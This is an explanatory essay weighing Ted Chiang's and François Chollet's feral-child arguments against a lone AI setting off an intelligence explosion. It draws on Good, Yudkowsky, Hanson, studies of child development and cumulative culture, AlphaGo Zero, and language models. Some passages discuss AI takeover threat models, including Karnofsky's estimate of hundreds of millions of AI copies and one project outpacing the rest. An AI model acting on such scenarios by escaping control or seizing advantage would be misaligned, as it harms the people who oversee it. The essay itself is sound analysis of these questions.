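# Ted Chiang's feral-child argument against a lone self-improving AI

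## What Chiang argued and where the feral child comes from

Ted Chiang's feral-child argument is an objection to the popular idea that an AI system working alone could repeatedly make itself smarter until it far surpassed humanity. Chiang is an American science fiction writer whose "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*. He argues, roughly, that a feral child, one who grows up with little or no human contact, does not become a genius or even an ordinary adult. A machine mind with no culture around it should do no better, because people learn most of what they can do from their societies.

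The argument combines two texts by Chiang. He made his case against self-improving machines in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay published in The New Yorker in March 2021. The feral child comes from a novella he published in 2010. The AI researcher François Chollet made much the same case in 2017, in a single piece that also used feral children.

### Good's argument and Chiang's complaint

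The idea Chiang attacks goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, he added that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, in his view, would be the last invention people ever need to make. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and the improved system makes the next improvement.

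The self-improvement loop is still in dispute. In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticized AI companies that expect their models to program better versions of themselves. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) calls this a recycled "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. The argument's age doesn't make it wrong, though, and Chiang objected to its structure.

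Good's first two steps are close to true by definition, because an ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at designing machines. The third step, the explosion, also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose people working at the limit of their skill build machine A. Since A designs better than they do, it can presumably build a machine B that they could not have built, and B may well be better than A. But the definition doesn't specify how much better. If each new machine brought half the gain of the one before, the gains (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) would never add up to more than 2, and the machines' abilities would level off.

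According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, Chiang compared the idea to an ontological argument. Ontological arguments try to prove that God exists from the definition of God. Anselm of Canterbury gave the classic version in the eleventh century. He defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that God must exist because a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in thought. Most philosophers think the argument is flawed, though they disagree about why. Good likewise starts with the definition of a superlative thing and ends with a forecast about the world.

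The parallel is inexact because Anselm concludes that God exists, while Good's three steps lead only to the conclusion that if someone builds such a machine, an explosion follows. So the complaint does little to weaken the first half of Good's argument, but it seriously weakens his use of "unquestionably", which hides every assumption about how the gains add up. Chiang challenged those assumptions, writing that the more we scrutinize them, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes" (quoted in Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

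One of Chiang's arguments concerns generality. A programmer can tune a program for a known task, but Chiang asked how far anyone can tune a system for every possible situation, including unfamiliar ones. The Mac Observer reports that he allowed for some improvement but objected that an explosion implies "essentially no limit". That overstates what Good needs, because improvement that eventually stops is still an explosion if it stops at a high enough level. The blogger cowtrix made this point in a reply to the essay, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, which granted that generality may have a ceiling but asked why it should be near the human level when it could just as well be a few orders of magnitude higher.

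Chiang argued that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole" and not in individuals. The science fiction writer and editor de Vries quotes this phrase from Chiang's essay in *Until Its Time Comes*. Civilization improves itself through cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. Scientists, for example, draw on the work of other scientists. Chiang's large example, by de Vries' account, was the Manhattan Project, which he said took the combined populations of the United States and Europe to put together. Even a brilliant person contributes a small part of such an effort and depends on others for the rest.

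A feral child would fit easily into that passage, but neither Olsen nor The Mac Observer reports one in the essay, and the replies by de Vries and cowtrix don't mention one.

### The hothouse experiment

The feral child appears in Chiang's fiction, in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), which imagines digital creatures called digients that learn from experience and that somebody has to raise. A company called Blue Gamma sells them as pets and hires a former zookeeper, Ana, to train them. New digients spend their first few months of subjective time in a hothouse, a simulation without live human company that runs so fast that those months take about a week. There they learn to interpret what they see, to move their limbs and what to expect of solid objects. When language and social life begin, the company slows the digients to real time, because people teach them from then on.

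Years later, some researchers at an AI institute wonder whether digients could form a culture of their own if left in a hothouse. They have no digients that can read and no interest in raising any, so when illicit copies of other people's digients begin to circulate, they collect as many literate ones as they can. The researchers put these copies on private islands with libraries of text and software and run the islands at hothouse speed. People on the discussion forums speculate about cities in a bottle.

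Every population goes feral. The digients are too mild for violence, so they drift into loose troops without leaders. At first they keep to their routine out of habit, reading and using their teaching software at school time and going to the playground to play. With nobody to reinforce the routine, they abandon it. They treat every object as a toy and gradually lose the skills they arrived with. They develop a culture of a sort instead, perhaps the kind that wild digients would have had.

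The researchers redesign the islands. They ask owners of educated digients to donate copies, to vary the population, and they devise automated incentives so that no person has to take part in real time. They also impose hardships so that idleness has consequences. A few of the new populations avoid going feral, but "none ever begin the climb toward technological sophistication".

The researchers attribute this failure to something missing from the Origami genome, the design behind most of their digients. Derek, an animator who is raising two digients named Marco and Polo, blames the researchers. He thinks they have missed a simple truth, that "complex minds can't develop on their own". If they could, he reasons, "feral children would be like any other", and children in bad orphanages would thrive too. He thinks a mind needs "cultivation by other minds" to come anywhere near its potential.

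Derek's conclusion fits the experiment less neatly than it seems to. These digients had one another, a library and an earlier education, so company and stored knowledge were not enough to keep them going. They lacked anyone who already knew more and cared whether they learned. That is a claim about upbringing, whereas the New Yorker essay's claim is about how many minds progress takes.

Later in the novella, a change of design removes much of the need for upbringing, which partly supports the researchers. The designers of a new genome, Sophonce, want digients that software can teach, so they favor asocial behavior and obsessive personalities. They discard the great majority of the results as psychologically malformed. But a tiny fraction, given the right tutoring programs, study happily for weeks of subjective time at hothouse speed without going feral, and some of them beat the older kinds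 on math tests after far less contact with people.

The resulting digients are narrow. A Sophonce digient called Drayta solves logic puzzles and wants to do nothing else. Another, Andro, is an excellent personal assistant to the man who trained him but refuses to work for anyone new unless that man is there to give the orders. The tutoring software is also itself a product of human culture. Ana comes to believe that common sense cannot be hurried at all. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager*, she reflects that twenty years of experience in the world takes twenty years to acquire, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

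None of this is evidence about real machines, since Chiang decided how the experiment would come out. He also presents the "simple truth" as Derek's opinion, which may not be Chiang's own. Derek has every reason to want cultivation to matter, because his devotion to Marco and Polo is straining his marriage. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), Chiang said that he looks for a philosophical question in an idea and then for a way to dramatize it. He said that the premise of this story is that digients are in a certain sense alive and have experiences, but that language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never have experiences, however large they grow.

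He had made a similar distinction two years before. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the strengths of its connections. Chiang told an interviewer, in Adelaide Fan Review's *Chiang* (2023), that it would be a real mistake to think of teaching a child that way. This makes it harder to use the novella to argue against present-day AI, because the less a trained network resembles a child, the less we can learn about it from a feral child.

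### Chollet's version

Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, had no such reservation, and used feral children as evidence about intelligence in general in his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, quoted much of the essay that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

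In those extracts, Chollet objects to the idea that intelligence is a "brain in jar" that can be improved regardless of its surroundings. He concedes that "empirical evidence is relatively scarce", but says that children who grow up outside human culture effectively become animals and cannot acquire language when they return. He writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." A gifted person ten thousand years ago fared better but still had no writing and, Chollet guesses, a language of fewer than 5,000 words. Likewise, he argues, an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today.

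Chollet then argues that no individual can build an AI, and that the work takes billions of brains over thousands of years, together with books, mathematics and computers. He writes that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI." He therefore expects superhuman AI, or at least allows for it, but denies that one such AI could design a greater one by itself, "no more than any of us can". He thinks AIs will join the civilization that made them and help it progress at roughly its current pace, since bottlenecks elsewhere will hold back any part that improves faster.

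The resemblance to Chiang's essay is close, and Chiang certainly knew some of Chollet's work. He appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast the same week The New Yorker published his essay, and the recommendations on the episode page, *The Author Behind ‘Arrival’ Doesn’t Fear AI* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2021), included Chollet's later paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". This shows that Chiang was interested in Chollet's work, but it doesn't show that he took the example from Chollet. Derek's remark about feral children came seven years before Chollet's, and Chiang and Chollet could easily have reached the same example separately.

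### Who answered whom

Some of the best-known replies to Chiang and Chollet predate the 2021 essay. Yudkowsky disputed almost every step of Chollet's reasoning more than three years before Chiang's essay came out. In 2018, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* on Slate Star Codex. He was answering an earlier piece in which Chiang had written that the superintelligence people fear sounds a lot like modern capitalism. Alexander objected that a resemblance cannot show a danger to be unreal. In the comments he wrote, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it." Chiang made an argument of that kind, about the machines themselves, in the New Yorker essay. There is no known direct answer to it from Alexander, Yudkowsky or any other prominent writer on AI risk.

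Alexander's objection is also relevant to the feral child. Whether isolation would cripple an AI depends on how the AI learns, though an analogy with children can suggest that it would.

The direct replies came from less prominent writers. De Vries accepted most of what Chiang said about civilization but disputed its relevance, because AI researchers don't develop programs that are cut off from the world. Search engines, de Vries argued, are in constant contact with their users, and neural networks take in data from every available source. cowtrix complained that Chiang kept reasoning about AI as if it were a very smart person, when a machine, unlike a brain, can take on more computing power. Both replies predate the widespread use of chatbots, and de Vries' point has become stronger since, as developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing.

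The argument has found more sympathy among academics. In a chapter for a volume on Chiang's philosophy, Stinson uses the digients to argue directly against the explosion, with GPT-4 as her example of advanced AI. She argues that Good's chain reaction is a slippery slope that works only if social and practical skills rise along with programming skill at every step. She also points to the novella's main plot, in which the digients' lives become more limited because the virtual world they run on goes out of fashion. An AI depends on servers, power and software updates that people maintain. This dependence is a reason to doubt that a lone AI could support itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could improve its own design while a company pays the bills.

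Chiang has not softened his position. In the podcast interview, which Really Duck Soup's *Ted Chiang* (2022) reposted in part, he predicted that software would progress from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, a mouse and then a dog, and he did not expect it to jump far above humans. In 2023 he told TIME that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is "a really interesting story idea", but that hearing people discuss it as something that will actually happen is "just jarring".

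He returned to the subject in an introduction to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, a 1911 novel about a superintelligent boy, in an edition that HiLobrow's *RADIUM AGE 1Q2025* (2025) dates to March 2025. In extracts published by (Roughly) Daily, he traces how people came to imagine such a being. The Great Chain of Being ranked humans between animals and angels, and nobody expected a creature to move up it. After Darwin, people could picture humanity as a point on a line that keeps going, and Francis Galton and the inventors of intelligence tests assigned numbers to positions on it. Chiang suspects that "intelligence" may one day look like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. He calls Silicon Valley's talk of the singularity, the moment when machines surpass us and the future becomes unimaginable, "positively eschatological in tone". The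 history strengthens his complaint against Good, because a definition based on surpassing people at everything already assumes some such scale, but it does not show that the scale is an illusion.

### The combined argument

Put together, the novella, the two essays and the remarks around them yield an argument with three premises:

1. A mind raised without culture achieves little.
2. Sustained progress needs many minds.
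3. A system cannot keep improving its own design.

Therefore a lone AI, one that works on improving itself without people or other AIs, will not set off an intelligence explosion.

This reconstruction draws on several texts, and Chiang never set out the argument in this form. The first premise is Derek's, and Chollet asserts it outright. The second appears in both Chiang's essay and Chollet's. The third summarizes Chollet's claim that no AI will build a greater one alone and Chiang's doubts about generality, which he supported with examples from I.Q. and from compilers, the programs that translate code so a machine can run it. The third premise has to be about individual systems because both men hold that civilization, also a system, has been improving itself for a very long time.

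If the third premise were true without exception, it would be enough by itself, and the feral child would be an illustration. The other two are easier to believe as rules of thumb, but they must also hold without exception for the conclusion to follow, because one machine that breaks the rule would be enough for Good's explosion.

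## Does a mind need a culture to become capable?

In the premise that a mind raised without culture achieves little, "culture" combines three separate things that a child normally gets from other people: inherited knowledge, including a language, a way of counting and the contents of books; upbringing, which is attention from someone who knows more and wants the child to learn; and continuing company to talk to and work with. Feral children lack all three, so they can't show which one matters. Other children, and some machines, have had only one or two.

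### Children who grew up alone

The best-documented feral child is Victor of Aveyron, who came out of the woods in southern France in January 1800, aged about twelve. Jean Itard, a young physician, worked with him for five years. Victor came to understand some language and read simple words, but he never learned to talk, although he could hear. The journalist John Last recounts in *What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI* that Itard even withheld food, water and affection in the hope that Victor would ask for them in words. Victor did learn something about other people. When the housekeeper wept for her dead husband while setting the table, he stopped what he was doing and comforted her.

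In 1970, child welfare authorities in Los Angeles County found Genie, a 13-year-old who had lived in near-total isolation since she was 20 months old. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, report that she went on to learn words better than grammar and understood more than she could say. Her progress was very slow, and she had lasting trouble with some grammatical structures. According to Last, she also couldn't tell whether a cup was behind a bowl or in front of it, though she knew both objects and their names. These limits are severe, but Chollet goes too far in describing such children as effectively animals.

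Nobody knows how much of this was due to the lack of culture. Victor may have had a disability from the start. The psychologist Uta Frith thinks he showed signs of autism, which could explain his silence and perhaps his abandonment. Serge Aroles, a surgeon who searched the archives on feral children, concluded that almost all the recorded cases are fakes and that Victor's scars came from abuse at home. Genie's isolation was itself extreme abuse. As Cormier and colleagues point out, it affected every part of her mental and social development, so we can't tell from her case what going without language does by itself.

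Abuse is associated with low test scores even among children who have plenty of people around them. The research review *Violence Exposure and Cognitive Outcomes Among Children in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes maltreated children in Brazil who had lower IQ and verbal scores than other Brazilian children, and reports similar problems in Pakistan and the Philippines. Derek's other example, the bad orphanage, involves far more children but has the same weakness. According to *Language Outcomes in Adults with a History of Institutionalization*, there is too little research to establish why children from institutions have trouble with language. Their general ability to learn may have suffered, or it may be nearly intact and the trouble may come from their early experience of language. *Revisiting the Case for ‘Feral’ Humans* concludes that existing descriptions of feral children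 generally rule out any insight into what caused their problems.

### Company without an inherited language

Deaf children provide better evidence, because many grow up in ordinary families but have little access to any language. In North America, at least 90% have hearing families, who typically don't sign.

Cormier and colleagues asked deaf users of British Sign Language to judge whether 168 signed sentences were grammatical. Half were ungrammatical because one part had been moved to the wrong place. After adjusting for nonverbal IQ and English reading skill, the researchers found that the later people had started to sign, the less accurate their judgments were, up to a starting age of about eight. Among people who had started after eight, accuracy did not decline with starting age, apparently because they already had English as a first language and could build on it.

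The study followed an earlier one on American Sign Language, which compared three groups of ten people: those who had signed from birth, those who had started between ages five and seven, and those who had started between eight and thirteen. All had signed for at least 13 years, yet the later starters still made more mistakes. So people need to receive a language early, and a family's company doesn't make up for its absence. But the damage is much narrower than Victor's or Genie's. These adults judged the grammar of sign language less accurately, but they preferred signing and had used it for most of their lives.

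Growing up without a full language affects more than grammar. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, cite studies in which deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe. People without number words also struggle to track exact quantities, even when everyone around them can count.

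Deaf children in Nicaragua created their own language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and used homemade gestures with their families. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. Teachers had little success teaching them Spanish, but the children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the bus. Younger children who joined in the 1980s made the shared gestures more regular, and the result was Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has its own grammar.

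This is almost the reverse of Chiang's hothouse experiment, in which the digients had libraries and one another and gradually lost their skills. The Nicaraguan children had one another and almost no language, and they created a language together. Being together gave them much of what children normally inherit. It took a community, though, since no child had invented anything comparable alone at home. And although these children lacked an inherited language, they still had parents, tools, cooked food and a school.

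### What people get from other people

In a 2007 study, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. Critics object that human experimenters tested everyone, which favored the children. If the result stands, toddlers start out with little advantage over chimpanzees in handling objects and a large one in learning from others.

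In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this kind of evidence to argue that humans owe their dominance to cumulative culture. He argues that even the simplest societies rely on techniques that no individual could work out in a lifetime. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating nardoo, a fern. Local people ate it safely because they had inherited a way of preparing it that removes a toxin. Burke and Wills were healthy adults with a normal upbringing, so their failure is easier to attribute to a lack of inherited knowledge than a feral child's is.

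Lupyan et al. apply the same idea to vocabulary. They argue that anyone can learn number words, though very few people could invent them, and that every language contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions.

### Brains and minds in general

All this evidence is about one family of animals. In the MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky disputed that the failure of feral children is evidence about other kinds of mind, though he didn't dispute the failure itself.

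Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which develops badly without light. Practically every human ancestor grew up with light, so evolution could settle on genes that rely on it. If a tenth of those ancestors had spent their childhood in total darkness, he argues, we would very probably have evolved a visual system that could wire itself up anyway, perhaps with a retina that sends in simple made-up shapes for practice. Children have always had people around them too, so their brains may need company to finish developing some basic machinery of thought. An engineer need not copy that arrangement, just as people build with steel and wheels even though natural selection never gave an animal steel bones or wheels.

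The reply does show that what is true of children need not be true of minds in general. Herrmann's result even supports it, because we should expect a species that specializes in learning from others to do badly without them. But the comparison fits upbringing and company better than inherited knowledge. Light triggers the development of the visual cortex but doesn't carry the discoveries of earlier generations. Chollet's gifted person of ten thousand years ago had parents, company and a normal brain, but still lacked writing and algebra, which a better-designed childhood would not have supplied.

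Yudkowsky responds to that example by asking why, if people could only take their opportunities one after another, a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through the same sequence much faster.

### What AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Human skill at Go is a good example of cumulative culture, passed on through a vast record of past games and by masters who play against children. DeepMind began training its earlier program, AlphaGo, on that record, but AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and played against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it was far better than any person. Yudkowsky writes that no human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters. He sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) couldn't surpass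 the human grasp of how to reason or do science in the same way.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the premise as a universal rule. It became superb at Go in isolation, by playing copies of itself, without using any human experience of the game.

Learning alone worked in Go because the game is unusually suited to it. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so millions of games take little time and everything learned from them applies in real play. The rules also determine who won. A biologist has neither advantage. A simulated cell differs from a real one in ways that may matter, experiments on real cells can go only as fast as the cells grow, and no set of rules determines whether a theory is right.

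Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He doubted that Go differs sharply from the general problems people solve, and pointed out that civilization had also taught itself by a sort of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens". That is true, but this took a great many people thousands of years of testing ideas against the world. To show that one machine could do it quickly, he would need to show that such testing can be sped up.

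In some subjects, a computer can check a learner's work. It can run a program to see whether it works, and it can check a formal proof line by line. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues used this kind of checking to train a language model without any exercises written by people. The model made up programming puzzles and tried to solve them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model got better at both programming and mathematics. But it had already learned from human writing before this training began, so only the last stage of its training used no human data.

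A direct test would systematically compare neural networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data, as Lupyan et al. suggest. They expect that a network without language could reach the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but predict that it would struggle with analogies, understanding other minds and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

### Language models and Derek's books

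Developers train language models to predict the next word of text that people wrote. According to Lupyan et al., an untrained network can't interpret implied meaning and is hardly systematic, meaning that it can't be relied on to handle "John loves Mary" just because it can handle "Mary loves John". Both abilities emerge as it learns from text. They explain that language already contains abstractions that people worked out over many generations, which are far easier to learn than to reinvent. They conclude that the intelligence of these models, like ours, depends on "the cognitive labor of countless human minds".

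This supports the premise if "culture" means inherited knowledge. It also means that a lone AI built from a language model would not be feral in that sense.

The same models count against Derek's view of upbringing. In the novella, Derek scoffs at the hothouse experiment because abandoned children won't teach themselves, however many books they have. That is probably true of children. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that exposure to speech alone is not enough for a child to learn it. But language models acquired most of their abilities from books and without a parent, in conditions very like the ones Derek describes.

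Language models differ from children in how much language they take in. The same article estimates that a child who hears speech for eight hours a day, at 3,600 words an hour, hears about 42 million words between the ages of one and five. Lupyan et al. note that language models take in orders of magnitude more than any person. The models also can't lose interest as the digients in the hothouse did, because a training program corrects the network after every guess and the network can't leave the training to do something else. The obsessive Sophonce digients are the closest thing to this in the story. Engineers do part of a caregiver's work when they set up the training, and a little more when they later give the model examples of good answers. This gives the model some upbringing, but much less than Derek thinks a mind needs.

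### A library or a pupil

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that language models are minds that need raising. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she classes them with writing, print and libraries as ways of getting information from other people. She asked her host, the economist Tyler Cowen, whether he or the Berkeley library knows more; a library can hold more information than any scholar without being a scholar itself.

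Cowen objected that Gopnik was ignoring reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He said that they could prove some theorems and that they beat most economists on problems he had just made up. Gopnik replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something the people around them didn't know. Cowen said they already did so in biology. His case has become stronger since, because AI systems, unlike libraries, have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

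Chiang's view here is close to Gopnik's. He told Crockett in January 2025 that language models are like a blurry copy of the internet, and that more data and computing power would not make them capable of "actual reasoning". The new proofs are evidence against his view too.

Gopnik may still be right about where the models' abilities come from, which would be an objection to the feral-child argument. If a language model is a compressed library of human culture, an AI that works in isolation still has much of that culture.

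Stinson makes the best case that AI needs raising. She compares how today's models are trained to an old-fashioned schoolroom, where the teacher quizzes the pupils and raps their knuckles for wrong answers. A model trained this way meets the world only through questions and answers, so she doubts that more data or faster processors alone will lead to general intelligence. She cites researchers who think machines should learn as children do, through several senses and with guidance, so that they learn the word "cup" by drinking from one. She also mentions a project in which researchers strap cameras to toddlers' heads and train AI models on the recordings. Her complaint that chatbots only mash together old content is much less convincing now, but her point about physical experience has held up better, and Gopnik shares it. In the same interview, Gopnik saw a giant gap between what language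 models could do and what robots could do in the real world, where two-year-olds experiment all day.

But experience is different from upbringing. On Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik describes her small son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, picked it up, turned it over and ate very little. Nobody was teaching him. A robot with a spoon, an avocado and enough time could learn from the same experiment. Gopnik thinks caregivers matter partly because their protection leaves children free to explore like this, but a laboratory can protect a robot without raising it.

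Chiang does not recommend raising AI like a child. When Crockett asked him about the idea, he treated it as a question about values rather than ability. He said that parents teach children to imagine how someone else would feel, and "we have no idea how to build a machine capable of that."

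## Does progress need many minds?

Someone can inherit everything earlier generations worked out and still have nobody to work with. Chiang imagined such a case in the New Yorker essay, in a passage that cowtrix quotes. An AI program as capable as an average human programmer would run for a year after its computer was made a hundred times faster. Chiang compared this to shutting an average person in a room for a century with only one programming job to do.

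Unlike a feral child, the person in the room grew up among people and learned to program, so the example bears on the second premise, that sustained progress needs many minds.

### What speed does by itself

The program's speed lets it do a hundred years of an average programmer's work in one year. A hundred average programmers could do as much in that year if the work divides into independent parts. If each step depends on the one before, the fast program does better, because the programmers would have to wait for one another. But more time doesn't help with a problem that is beyond an average programmer's ability.

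Faster thinking doesn't speed up progress to the same degree, either. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster, partly because they would have to rely on smaller experiments. Speed also makes isolation worse, so a fast program needs colleagues that think as fast as it does. If a colleague outside takes a day to answer a question, the wait feels like a hundred days to the person in the room, who thinks a hundred times faster.

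Chiang's example assumes a single program of average ability with no contact with the outside world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Chiang's program has some speed, but it is one mind of average ability, so the example is not an argument against collective or quality superintelligence.

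### Larger groups of people

In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that inventions come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, all of which are more common where many people can learn from one another. Different people often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection, which suggests that the ideas in circulation matter more than the particular genius. On this account, a society's rate of innovation depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they copy one another and how much they differ.

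In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players saw how to make an arrowhead, which was easy, and a fishing net, which was hard. In each round they chose one to make, and they could learn from what others in their group had done. The larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

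Nicolas Fay and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with paper planes in *Increasing Population Size Can Inhibit Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2019). Most of their 543 participants learned from planes made by one, two or four people in the previous "generation". Among them, the planes flew farther over the generations only when each participant learned from one person. People who worked alone, making one plane after another, improved about as much. The researchers suspect that seeing several examples at once overloaded people's working memory, a limit that a machine may not have.

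Yudkowsky takes a chess game as evidence that human minds combine badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, and concludes that one slightly better mind can beat a thousand others working in parallel.

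The game is weaker evidence than it looks. The crowd played much better than its members could have alone. Kasparov needed 62 moves to win and said he had never put so much effort into a game, although hardly any of his opponents could have troubled him individually. His win suggests that a strong mind may not need many others working alongside it. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier masters, so the win doesn't show that such a mind could do without its predecessors.

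### How many copies?

Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to learn from scratch, while a computer can copy its knowledge to other computers. A company that has trained one expert AI can therefore run thousands of copies if it has enough computers.

In a well-known 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The estimate predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations per second, then a copy uses about 3.15 × 10^21 operations in a year, which has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Dividing 10^30 by that annual use gives about 320 million copies. The result depends on the figures for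 training and for running a copy, which were both guesses about a machine that nobody had built.

The number is much smaller for a real model. In 2024, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, so the computation that trained Llama could produce about 47 trillion tokens. A copy that writes ten tokens a second without a break produces about 315 million a year, so the same computation could run roughly 150,000 copies for a year.

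That is about two thousand times fewer than in the first calculation, and Llama was not a human-equivalent AI. Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, which would further reduce the number of useful workers. Even so, 150,000 is more than the roughly 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Chiang's point was that whole populations supported that project. Copies need chips and electricity to support them, but nobody has to raise and educate each one.

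### Do copies think alike?

By Muthukrishna and Henrich's standards, a population of identical programs is excellent at copying and could be very well connected, but it may have too little variety because its members are likely to share blind spots.

Suppose n copies of an AI estimate the same quantity, each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ is 0.5, the average of a million copies' estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates with the same variance.

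This is a serious problem when the copies have to make a judgment that nobody can check. It matters less when they are searching for a proof, because one success is enough and a computer can check it. Developers can also make copies differ by giving them different instructions or information, or by adding randomness to their answers.

Even a single model may contain useful variety. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes experiments in which reasoning models simulated debates among several points of view while solving problems. The models did this more when developers rewarded them only for accuracy, although nobody had trained them to debate. The experimenters amplified these debates and concluded that they help to explain why such models do better on hard problems. If so, good reasoning is a social process, as Chiang's view would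 suggest, but one machine can supply all the participants.

### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson defended a view close to Chiang's in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else by using its own discoveries to make more. Hanson expected growth to be spread across an economy in which many groups specialize and trade tools. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations in different places, and that a project that tried to make everything itself would have to outdo all the others combined.

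Yudkowsky answered that AIs with different designs might be unable to trade what they had learned, because one system's knowledge might not work in another. The leading project would then keep most of its gains. So the disagreement depends largely on whether an AI project gains more from its own work or from what it can get from others.

Hanson has been more accurate on that point so far. AI companies sell access to their models, and systems with quite different designs can exchange text and code. But a company can also keep its best model to itself or choose who gets to use it, which limits the advantage to a few people or organizations.

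### A proof on the third day

One of the AI proofs of November 2026 involved this kind of trade. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system and proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It states that at least one variable must have a substantial influence on the result, no matter how many variables there are. More exactly, if the polynomial has degree d and variance v, some variable's influence is at least a fixed power of v/d. It follows that, on yes-or-no questions about most random data, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Swayne (2026) notes in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the limit applies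 to reads and not to total computing time.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of its run. PSI refers to "instances" of the Anthropic model, so the system used more than one, but it is unclear how many. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much the research system contributed and how much the model did.

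The proof draws heavily on earlier mathematicians' work. PSI credits ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer, and others. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) divide the argument into four main steps and connect each to existing research.

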